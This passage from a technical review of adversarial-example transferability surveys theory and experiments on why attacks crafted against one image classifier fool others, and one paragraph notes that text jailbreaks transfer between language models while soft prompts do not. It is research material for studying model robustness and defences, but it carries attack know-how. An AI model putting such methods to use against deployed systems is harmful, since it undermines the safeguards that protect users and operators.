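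*TRS* (2021) made the point formally. It calls a model β-smooth if its input gradient never changes by more than β per unit of distance, and proves upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer in terms of β and the cosine. Gradients at right angles guarantee low transfer only if both models are also smooth. Without smoothness, two models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have nearly the same decision boundary. (An ensemble that *TRS* trained only for unlike gradients got every digit wrong under one white-box attack, while one trained for smoothness as well got 93% right.)

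The lower bound is too loose to predict much. It includes a penalty of roughly √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over all inputs. If the other constants are as small as *TRS* assumes, the bound guarantees some transfer only when S is above 0.5, and S is usually far lower for separately trained networks.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, tightened the bound by replacing β with the curvature near real data. They wanted to explain why networks trained on slightly altered adversarial examples make better sources than ordinary networks, while training on heavily altered ones makes them worse. Their measurements suggest that training on slight alterations makes the source much smoother and only somewhat reduces its alignment with ordinary targets, but that heavier alterations add hardly any smoothness and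 reduce alignment further.

This partly contradicts Demontis and colleagues, who found that smoother sources are better on average. Zhang and colleagues compared two other training methods. One penalizes large input gradients, and the other, sharpness-aware minimization, seeks parameters where small changes barely affect the loss. The gradient penalty produced smoother sources, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, attacks made with them fooled a ResNet-50 62.3% of the time at a budget of 4/255, compared with 76.1% for sharpness-aware minimization. At 16/255 both rates exceeded 99%, so testing only at that budget would have hidden the difference.

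Large perturbation budgets can also produce transfer between models whose gradients barely align. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* marks each pixel value as +1, −1 or 0 for a positive, negative or negligible gradient, then takes the cosine between two models' maps. This cosine was near zero between ordinary classifiers, and also between ordinary and hardened ones. At a budget of 16/255, a plain iterative attack made against an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time on average, compared with about 78% when the attack was made against a hardened Swin-B.

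The targets and the budget were the same, so gradient size can't explain the gap. The paper attributes such results partly to visible damage to the image. Small differences in alignment may also have contributed, since in so many dimensions an alignment near zero can still be well above chance.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) found a similar mismatch in networks that detect motion. It compared 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, wired according to a map of its neurons, with six conventional networks trained on the same task. The average cosine between fly models was 0.14, and conventional networks of the same size were less well aligned. When all attacks had the same size limit, 61% transferred between fly models and 50% between conventional networks, which is the order that the cosines predict. When each attack was only as large as needed to fool its source model, the order reversed, with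 15% transferring between fly models and 29% between conventional networks.

The formula assumes equal budgets, so the reversal doesn't refute it. But the reversal does show that how the experimenter sets the budget can affect which group seems to share more weaknesses. The figures for conventional networks are also uncertain, because they come from only six networks in three sizes.

### Gradients that drift apart during an attack

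Two models' gradients may be well aligned at the original image but become less so over the many steps of an iterative attack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, tracked the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients during an attack on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. After some initial steps, the gradients grew less and less alike.

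They traced the drift to two parts of the gradient calculation. Many networks contain units that output zero unless their input is positive, and the altered image may turn different units on or off in each model. The other part is p − y, where p is the list of the model's probabilities for the labels and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Suppose the picture shows a cat. After a few steps, the source may give truck a probability of 99%, while the target still ranks cat first and dog second. The source's gradient now pushes the image further towards truck, although it would be easier to make the target misclassify the image as a dog.

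When Li and colleagues gave the source either the target's switches or the target's p − y during the attack, transfer improved markedly. Having the target's p − y mattered more in the early steps, and having its switches mattered slightly more by the end. The gap between the two models' predictions can grow during an attack because each step works better on the source than on the target. The wider gap then makes the next step work less well on the target.

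An attacker can't copy these values from a model whose internals are hidden. Li and colleagues instead reduced the alteration's effect on the source model's middle layers when calculating the gradient, so that the source's predictions stayed less wrong and closer to the target's. After 100 steps, the gradients were better aligned and the success rate on the target was four percentage points higher.

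Drift could explain why Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack transferred better than their iterative ones. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) similarly concludes that optimizing harder against the source model does not by itself improve transfer.

Other recent theory studies the point where an attack ends up. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) defines an attack loss that is low when the attack works, and shows that this loss on the target is at most the sum of three terms: the loss on the source, how much that loss rises at nearby points, and the largest disagreement between the two models in that neighborhood. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* similarly splits the target's risk into the source's risk and a gap that grows as the source and target populations of models differ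 more. Both results give attackers a reason to prefer alterations that still work when changed slightly. They are less informative about shared vulnerability, because they don't predict how much the models disagree.

### Text and internal representations

Applying the formula to language models is harder because text is discrete. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient describes the effect of a small change to an embedding, but someone writing a prompt can only replace one token with another. That often changes the embedding a lot, so the gradient may predict the new loss poorly. The malware experiment suggests that the formula can still work when inputs are discrete, since its features were all yes or no, but those classifiers were far closer to linear than a language model is.

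Two language models often split text differently and use embeddings of different lengths, so their gradients belong to different spaces and the cosine between them may be undefined. An experimenter could instead compare how the same edits to a prompt change each model's loss. Even within one model, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) found only a noisy relationship between how well a predicted gradient matched the true one and how often the resulting attack worked.

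*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* uses a simple construction to show why it matters where an attack enters the model. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network rotates the representation by Q and rotates the weights to match, which leaves the output unchanged:

(Qw) · (Qφ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks compute the same function, so their input gradients are identical and every attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead alters the representation directly, by a step of length ε along w, the first network's output rises by ε‖w‖, but the second's rises by only ε‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This is Demontis and colleagues' formula applied inside the network. For a random rotation in many dimensions, cos θ is close to zero, so the attack almost certainly fails on the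 second network.

The paper reports a matching contrast in real language models. Text jailbreaks can transfer, but soft prompts, which are lists of numbers optimized and inserted in place of token embeddings, did not. A soft prompt could fail to transfer even between two models with identical behavior, so such a failure is weak evidence that the models have different vulnerabilities.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes that separately trained models have similar input gradients because of how they store information. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The concepts' directions must then overlap, so a small push along one also moves others. In artificial tasks with controlled amounts of superposition, superposition alone was enough to make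 networks vulnerable. Models trained on similar data also developed similar patterns of overlap, so a push that exploited one model's pattern tended to work on another model. If this also holds in large networks, it would be one explanation for gradient alignment, alongside those based on non-robust features in the data.

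## Theory: shared data features and close decision boundaries

Separately trained models may have aligned gradients because they learned from similar data. People recognize dogs in photographs by features such as ears and tails, but photographs of dogs may also contain faint pixel patterns that people can't see and that are rarer in other photographs. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label. If two classifiers rely on the same faint pattern, an attacker who alters it can fool both.

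### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this argument precise. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. An attacker who may add any small change δ can push the feature the wrong way on every image, which lowers the average to

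E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)]

If this second average is negative, the useful feature is non-robust. Suppose a faint texture has the value +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images, so the first average is 0.8. If a small change can shift the texture's value by 2, the second average is −1.2, and the texture points to the wrong label. If the same change could shift the value by only 0.3, the second average would still be positive, at 0.5.

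To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They then altered each training image slightly so that the network gave it the next label on the list, and stored the image under that wrong label. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog but was now labeled as a frog. A new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the visible shapes in the training images were paired with the wrong labels, the new network's correct answers must have come from the faint patterns added by the alterations.

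Accuracy was higher, at 63.3%, when the wrong labels were random, but that result is harder to interpret. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the alterations also contain weak traces of robust features, which explained at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in a test with random labels. Such traces can't easily explain the result with fixed labels, because there the robust features in the original pictures point to the wrong answer.

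Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the relabeled images. If an architecture can learn the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 used, it should do well on ordinary photographs after this training. A normally trained network of the same architecture should also be easy to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. As predicted, more attacks transferred to the architectures with higher test accuracy. The pattern also held for targeted attacks.

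This is good evidence for the data account, but it covers only five architectures, and all the attacks came from one kind of network, ResNet-50. An architecture that readily learns any faint pattern would score high on both measures, even without a special overlap with ResNet-50. Testing several source architectures would help separate the two explanations.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain useful non-robust features. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared models trained to predict labels with models trained in other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features that helped one type of model were not useful to the others, and attacks transferred poorly between types. Two models may therefore need to learn in a similar way from similar data before they share these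 features.

Correlations in the training data also affect transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on artificial inputs, varying only the random seed within each experiment. When the inputs were independent of one another, 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% did, and when correlations linked all the classes, 98% did. Strong correlations tightly constrained how the networks could arrange the classes internally, so they all learned nearly the same arrangement. With independent inputs, the networks all learned the task but arranged the classes differently.

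### Attacks on one network's quirks

Not every adversarial example uses a feature of the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that fooled the source network but not ten others. He then tested the resulting examples on a network that had played no part in the attack, and repeated the relabeling experiment with them. Wang and colleagues later made attacks that also fooled the source but not other models.

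| Attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Success on the source | Success on a new network | Test accuracy after training on the relabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard iterative | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Built not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A new network trained on the attacks that didn't transfer learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features, and that this result adds to the evidence linking features to transfer.

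Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data have no faint patterns to exploit. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet-18 that had memorized the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel.

Attacks exploit such quirks less often as the perturbation budget grows. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four sister networks that differed from the source only in random seed. They scored each successful attack by how far it moved the sisters' average prediction, as a fraction of the typical difference between real images of the two classes. They treated attacks with very low scores as exploiting quirks of the source. On CIFAR-10, the share of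 attacks that scored below 0.1 was 64.3% at a budget of 1/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

A network's quirks thus seem to take smaller perturbations to exploit than its non-robust features, so a low transfer rate at a tiny perturbation budget may only mean that the attacks exploited the quirks first. Because the score measures transfer, it can't establish that the attacks that transfer use features of the data, but a separate test supports that interpretation. After random cropping, rotation and recoloring, about 95% of standard attacks still produced the attacker's label, while about 86% of the images from attacks built not to transfer went back to their original label.

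Sharpness-aware minimization, the training method that gave Zhang and colleagues better source models, reduced the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It barely changed the size of alteration needed to exploit features of the data. This could be part of the reason such networks make good source models, since they have fewer quirks of their own for an attack to exploit.

### Counting shared attack directions

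An attacker may be able to fool a model by altering the same image in many different ways. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many orthogonal directions of change fool each model. Orthogonal directions are at right angles to one another, so none is a mixture of the others.

An attack doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. Suppose that a direction raises the loss enough if its cosine with the gradient is at least α. The squares of the gradient's cosines with any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so k such directions require k · α² ≤ 1, which gives

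k ≤ 1/α²

If a fifth of the gradient's full effect is enough, α is 0.2 and the set can contain up to 25 directions. The number of directions can never exceed the number of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues constructed the largest possible set for each of several values of α, tested every direction in each set and kept the set with the most successes.

They first tested two fully connected networks on MNIST digits. In these networks, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They then tested two convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. The changes had a length of at most 5, about the same as changing all 784 pixels by 0.18.

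| Pair of networks | Directions that fooled the source | Of these, directions that fooled the target | Transfer rate of a single gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 94% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 69% |

The transfer rate was about a quarter lower for the convolutional pair than for the other pair, but the average number of shared directions per image was more than 90% lower. The transfer rate greatly overstates how many weaknesses the convolutional networks have in common, because an attack along the gradient tends to find a shared direction even when there are only a few.

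Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to length 5, also worked, fooling the fully connected source model 99% of the time and its target 89% of the time. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%. Adversarial examples therefore fill a continuous region around an image, called an adversarial subspace, and two models' regions can overlap. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the overlap consists of non-robust features that both models use.

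Like transfer rates, the counts depend on the method. Another search on the same fully connected networks, limited to the region where the source model is exactly linear, found an average of 2.58 directions, of which 0.45 transferred.

### Distances between decision boundaries

If many directions fool both models, their decision boundaries (where the predicted label changes) should lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the boundaries by moving away from a test image x in a direction d until each model changed its label. If model 1's label changes at distance m₁ and model 2's at m₂, the boundaries are |m₁ − m₂| apart in that direction.

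"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" compared the decision boundaries of logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network along three directions from an image: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image with a different label, and towards a random point. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary, even in directions unrelated to an attack. An attack that goes slightly beyond the boundary of the model it was made on is therefore likely to cross the other model's boundary as well. Attacks made on the support vector machine were an exception, with much larger gaps.

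In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the gap between that boundary and an ordinary target's was 0.32. For a hardened target, the gap rose to 0.63. An attack of length 2.27 (1.64 + 0.63) should reach the hardened network's boundary in a typical case, and the attacks were 5 long.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that hardening had left the decision boundary roughly in place and had mainly made the gradients less useful to a white-box attacker. This conclusion doesn't seem to hold for stronger hardening on other data. When Crawford and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks using gradients from their sister networks, the average perturbation length needed to fool a network was 0.38 for ordinary networks and 1.61 for hardened ones.

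A perturbation of length 5 is also large for MNIST. For logistic regression, the decision boundary was only about 4 away in the direction of the nearest real digit with another label. Some of the transfer at this length may therefore come from changes large enough to make a digit look partly like a different one.

### An attack that needs no source model

If transfer comes from the data, an attacker should be able to fool models using the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on models that tell 3s from 7s. They subtracted the average 3 from the average 7, scaled the difference to a length of 4, then added it to each 3 and subtracted it from each 7. Some of the altered digits showed a faint trace of the other digit, but a person could still read them.

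| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four models relied at least partly on the average difference between the classes. The linear and quadratic models that didn't rely on it were inaccurate, so for this task any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model will share the weakness. The convolutional network was the least affected by the shift, probably because its internal features don't preserve the shift's direction as well.

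### A theorem on shared perturbations

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a more general result that covers classifiers of any kind. They assume that nature produces images in two steps. It first draws a list z of d random numbers, each from a standard bell curve, and then a function g, called the generator, turns the list into an image g(z). The generator must be smooth, so that similar lists give similar images:

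‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖)

Here ω is an increasing function that limits how much the image can change when the list changes by a given distance.

Take two classifiers, f and h, that disagree on at most a fraction δ of images. Assume also that f gives no label to more than a fraction ½ − δ of them. Then the probability that a random image has a single change v, of length at most η, that alters the label given by both classifiers is at least

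1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ

In words, two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial perturbations on most images, provided that η is large enough.

The proof uses the fact that, under a bell curve in many dimensions, almost every point is within a short distance of any region that contains at least half of the probability. When both classifiers label an image a cat, the lists whose images neither classifier labels a cat form such a region, so a short step from the original list usually leads into it. Because the generator is smooth, this step changes the image by a limited amount. The term 2δ accounts for images on which the classifiers disagree before the step.

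Suppose that the image never changes by more than the list does, so ω⁻¹(η) = η, and that each classifier is wrong on 1% of images, so δ is at most 0.02. For η = 3, the formula gives 1 − 0.014 − 0.04, or about 95% of images. Whether a change of length 3 is small depends on d. If images are about as long as their lists, a typical image has a length of about 10 when d is 100, and the shared change is about 30% of that. When d is 10,000, the typical length is about 100 and the shared change is about 3% of it.

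The theorem relies heavily on the smoothness assumption, which is doubtful for images that fall into distinct classes. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proved that a generator of this kind must change steeply somewhere to produce well-separated groups of images. A steep generator makes ω large, and the theorem then guarantees only large shared changes.

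The guarantees are also loose in practice. Fawzi and colleagues used the single-classifier version of the theorem to calculate that a quarter of CIFAR-10 images must have an adversarial change no larger than 10% of a typical image's norm. The measured figure was about 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for a hardened one. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the tiny changes that fool real networks transfer.

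The theorem also does not require the object in the picture to stay the same. The change used in the proof turns one image into another that the generator could have produced, so a cat may become a dog. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the single-classifier result would apply to human vision too. The theorem establishes only that some shared change exists, so an attack computed on f may still find a change that fools f alone.

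### Accurate models with different weaknesses

Two models can be accurate and easy to fool without being vulnerable to the same attacks. Tramèr and colleagues constructed an example using images of the digits 3 and 7. On the original images, a linear and a quadratic model were both more than 98% accurate, and attacks of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then changed two pixels in the center of every image so that the two had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

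The product p · q is therefore negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A quadratic model can multiply pixels together, so it can use this product to tell the two digits apart perfectly. A linear model can only add up weighted pixels, and since neither pixel predicts the digit by itself, it still has to use the digit's shape.

Ordinary gradient attacks still fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. The transfer rate between the models fell sharply, even though each was as vulnerable to white-box attacks as before.

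The example is artificial, but attacks also transferred little between Stevinson and colleagues' networks when their inputs were independent, and Nakkiran's attacks didn't transfer even between networks of the same design. Transfer at a small budget is thus evidence that two models use common features, but a lack of transfer doesn't show that either model is robust or guarantee that one will catch attacks on the other. In the digit example, an attacker who made both changes to the same image fooled both models.

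## Experiments comparing image classifiers

Researchers can test these theories on published, pretrained networks. They usually use ImageNet classifiers because dozens are available with very different designs, and most were trained on the same photographs.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made the first large comparison of this kind in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five published networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five classified correctly. They made untargeted and targeted examples against each network, choosing target labels far in meaning from the true ones, such as "sea lion" for a picture of a pug.

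The untargeted examples fooled the other networks 61–95% of the time. The targeted examples always worked on their source, but the other networks gave the chosen label only 0–4% of the time. Larger alterations didn't raise this rate. The highest rate was 10% even when the chosen label only had to be among a network's five most likely labels. With 1,000 labels, an occasional match is more than random guessing would produce, and random noise produced none. But each percentage point is one image, so the differences between 1% and 4% mean little.

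The alterations were large by later standards. Their root-mean-square size was about 23 on the 0–255 scale, while an attack with a budget of 16/255 cannot exceed 16 on this measure. When Liu and colleagues kept it below 2, even untargeted examples transferred poorly.

To make targeted examples transfer, they attacked four networks at once and tested the examples on the fifth. The fifth network now gave the chosen label 38–46% of the time if it was a ResNet, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet. The ResNets were probably easier to fool because the other two ResNets were always among the four attacked. The same examples also had some effect on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data the researchers didn't know. They judged that 18% of the targeted examples made against four networks got a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those made against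 VGG-16 alone.

The low targeted transfer rates of 2016 were partly a limit of the attacks, which improved slowly at first. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team reports that its untargeted attack fooled a held-out test network 92% of the time, but that its targeted attack did not transfer well. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures at all. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reported a targeted rate of 47% from a VGG-19 to a ResNet-50, almost nine times that of the best earlier attack that optimized each image individually. Its method trains a separate network to produce the alterations.

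Liu and colleagues also looked for a geometric reason why untargeted attacks transfer so much more easily than targeted ones. The five networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to one another, but their decision boundaries lined up. The researchers plotted a plane around a photograph of an anemone fish, using VGG-16's gradient and one random direction as axes, and colored each point by the label each network gave it. The correctly labeled region had almost the same outline for all five networks, so an alteration that moved the image out of that region for one network usually did so for the others. Farther out, the wrong labels differed from network to network. An untargeted attack needs the networks to agree only on the boundary of the correct region, while a targeted attack also needs them to agree on the wrong label. The plot covers a single photograph, so it illustrates this explanation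 more than it tests it.

### Same and different mistakes

An untargeted attack can fool two networks into giving different wrong answers. If an altered picture of a cat makes the source network answer "dog", the target network may answer "cat", "dog" or "frog". In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) call "dog" a same mistake and "frog" a different mistake. They counted both kinds of mistake among the attacks that had fooled the source, using three image datasets with ten classes each.

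Most of the attacks that transferred caused both networks to make the same mistake. The more attacks transferred between two networks, the more mistakes they shared, with correlations above 0.99. Networks whose decision boundaries were close together by Tramèr and colleagues' distance measure also shared more mistakes.

They report full counts for one experiment, in which they made targeted adversarial examples from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images against a ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG-16. They then repeated the attack with a DenseNet-121 as an additional source model.

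| Attack made against | Fooled ResNet-18 | VGG-16 still correct | Different mistake | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

In the first row, 676 attacks transferred, and 63% of those led VGG-16 to the same wrong label as ResNet-18, against 11% by chance. With the additional source, that share rose to 80%. Waseda and colleagues' explanation is that an attack on two networks has to use non-robust features that both rely on, and they point to the fall in different mistakes from 250 to 216. That fall is misleading because the second attack also fooled ResNet-18 less often. Among the attacks that did fool ResNet-18, different mistakes rose slightly, from 5.5% to 7.2%, while same mistakes tripled from 9% to 28%.

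In one test on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, about 20% of attacks caused different mistakes even in networks that had the same architecture and started from the same initial parameters. With a larger perturbation budget, the networks made the same mistake more often, but made different mistakes no less often.

The proposed explanation is that one altered image can contain faint features of two classes, and that each network gives more weight to one of them. To test this, Waseda and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images so that ResNet-18 classified them as one randomly chosen class and VGG-16 as another, which worked more than 90% of the time. They then trained new networks on these images, using the wrong classes as labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. Networks trained with ResNet-18's wrong labels classified 51–54% of ordinary images correctly, and a VGG-16 trained with VGG-16's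 wrong labels reached 71%, so the same images contained useful features of both classes. But a ResNet-18 trained with VGG-16's labels reached only 10.2%, no better than guessing. Either that architecture couldn't learn the features VGG-16 used or the training run failed.

Requiring the same wrong label is a stricter test when there are more classes. On images of 100 aircraft models, only 6–10% of the targeted attacks that transferred from ResNet-18 to VGG-16 produced the same wrong label in both networks, compared with 1% expected by chance. Untargeted attacks produced the same wrong label much more often. When they caused different mistakes, the two wrong labels tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer, so counting only exact matches understates what the networks have in common.

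### Similarity by attack transferability

Five networks are too few to reveal which kinds of network share vulnerabilities. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69. For each pair of networks, A and B, they took the images that both classified correctly and made two adversarial examples from each image, one against A and one against B. They then tried each example on the other network and combined the results into a score called Similarity by Attack Transferability, or SAT:

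SAT(A, B) = ln max{ εₛ, 100 · (1 / 2|X|) · Σ [ 1(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 1(B(x_A) ≠ y) ] }

Here X is the set of images, x_A is the example made against A, x_B is the example made against B, and y is the correct label. Each 1(·) equals 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum is the average success rate over the two directions, as a percentage, and SAT is its natural logarithm. The small constant εₛ only prevents a logarithm of zero when nothing transfers. If A's examples fool B 20% of the time and B's fool A 10% of the time, the average is 15% and SAT is ln 15, or 2.71. The maximum SAT is ln 100, about 4.61.

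Averaging the two directions makes the score symmetric but hides any difference between them. This loss of information is moderate, since a version that uses only one direction, and so needs less computation, correlated with the full score at 0.82.

All 69 networks came from a public library, PyTorch Image Models, and each classified between 79% and 83% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. Hwang and colleagues excluded networks that were trained on extra data, were trained to imitate another network, or took unusually large or small images. They attacked 5,000 images with projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack, using 50 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. For one pair of networks, they repeated the measurement on ten different samples of 5,000 images, and the average success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.77 percentage points. The choice of attack also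 mattered little, since scores from a stronger set of attacks on eight of the networks correlated with the original scores at 0.98.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the networks into ten groups, a number set by the researchers, so that networks in the same group had high scores with one another. Many of the networks are transformers, which cut an image into patches and use an operation called self-attention to combine information across patches.

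| Cluster | Typical design | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformers and similar networks with 16×16-pixel patches | ViT-S, DeiT-S, ResMLP-S24 |
| 2 | Networks with 4×4-pixel patches, mostly transformers | Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, ConvNeXt-T |
| 3 | Other transformers, some mixed with convolutions | XCiT-M24, PiT-S, Visformer-S |
| 4 | Convolutional networks with some self-attention | HaloNet-50, BoTNet-26 |
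| 5 | The same, most with a further attention mechanism | SE-BoTNet-33, SE-HaloNet-33 |
| 6 | ResNets and close relatives | ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 |
| 7 | Networks designed by automated search | EfficientNet-B2, MixNet-XL |
| 8 | Mixed | NFNet-L0, PoolFormer-M48 |
| 9 | Mixed | ViT-B with 32×32-pixel patches, RegNetX-320 |
| 10 | Convolutional networks, mostly of the CSP family | CSPResNet-50, CSPDarkNet-53 |

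The clusters only partly follow the usual division between convolutional networks and transformers. The clustering put ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, with the transformers in cluster 2, which also use 4×4 patches, and put ViT-B, a transformer, with convolutional networks. Hwang and colleagues also trained a model to predict SAT from 13 design choices. The basic type of network was the most informative choice, but the design of the first layers, which turn pixels into features, mattered about as much as familiar components such as the activation function.

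The researchers also compared networks of a single architecture trained in different ways, to judge how large the differences between architectures were. The table converts each mean score back into a percentage.

| What differed | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training recipe | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

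Across the 69 architectures, the mean was 2.73, or about 15%. (These percentages are geometric means, because the averaging took place on the logarithms. Two pairs at 5% and 45% would average 15% this way, not 25%, so the ordinary averages are probably somewhat higher.)

About two thirds of attacks thus still work after retraining from a new random start, but fewer than a third do after a change of recipe, such as altering the training images differently or pretraining without labels. Hwang and colleagues conclude that designing a new architecture diversifies models more than retraining an old one. The order of the scores supports this, but the size of the architecture effect is uncertain because the 69 networks also differed in random start, settings and, to some extent, recipe. For ResNet-50, a new recipe alone accounts for almost two thirds of the fall in SAT from 4.23 to 2.73. If recipes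 varied as much among the 69 networks as among the retrained ResNets, architecture would account for only the rest.

**Combining models.** If SAT measures a meaningful kind of similarity, two networks with a low score should gain more from being combined. For all 2,346 pairs, the researchers averaged the two networks' outputs and calculated the error reduction, which is how far the combined error falls below the two networks' average error, as a percentage of that average. For example, if two networks are each wrong on 20% of images and together on 18%, the error reduction is 10%. Error reduction had a correlation of −0.32 with SAT, so less similar pairs tended to gain more, but SAT accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between pairs.

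Choosing networks by cluster had a correspondingly small benefit. Five networks from different clusters reduced the error by 14.1%, compared with 12.6% for five from one cluster. Five chosen at random reduced it by 14.0%, since a random choice from ten clusters is usually diverse. SAT is therefore more useful in practice for avoiding a set of near-copies than for finding an especially good combination.

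Results for distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger teacher, were mixed. Across 25 teachers for a small transformer, the correlation between SAT and the student's accuracy was −0.32, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.70 among transformer teachers and −0.51 among the others.

Hwang and colleagues also found that pairs of networks with high SAT more often gave the same wrong label. Like Waseda and colleagues, they tested this on attacked images, so the result isn't evidence that the networks make the same mistakes on ordinary images.

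### Equal accuracy and hardened networks

Comparing only networks with 79–83% accuracy removes one confounder, transfer caused by a target being bad at the task. But networks that are equally accurate on ordinary images can still differ in how large an alteration it takes to fool them. A network that is unusually easy to fool will tend to have high SAT with all the others, because the score does not correct for chance.

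Because of the accuracy limit, the researchers also excluded networks hardened by adversarial training, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, five hardened ResNet-18s had a mean SAT of 3.15, or 23%, which looks similar to the effect of a new recipe. However, the comparison is unfair to the hardened networks because even direct attacks on them often fail, which lowers their highest possible score.

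In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) hardened 36 ImageNet architectures with one training method. They chose four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, using an ordinary and a hardened version of each. They altered 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and measured how many the targets still classified correctly.

| Source | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
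|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The 2,000 images included some that the targets would have misclassified without any attack, so comparisons within a column are safest. Switching from ordinary to hardened sources lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 6 percentage points and that of hardened targets by 35. The two falls should have been more alike if hardened networks were just better sources in general. Hardened networks, both convolutional networks and transformers, apparently have common weaknesses that ordinary networks share much less. Awad and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to similar robust features, but they used a single hardening method, which may have made the networks more alike than other hardened networks would be.

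A ranking of architectures by SAT therefore applies to ordinary networks. Among networks hardened against adversarial examples, training method may well matter more than architecture.

### Predicting transfer from internal similarity

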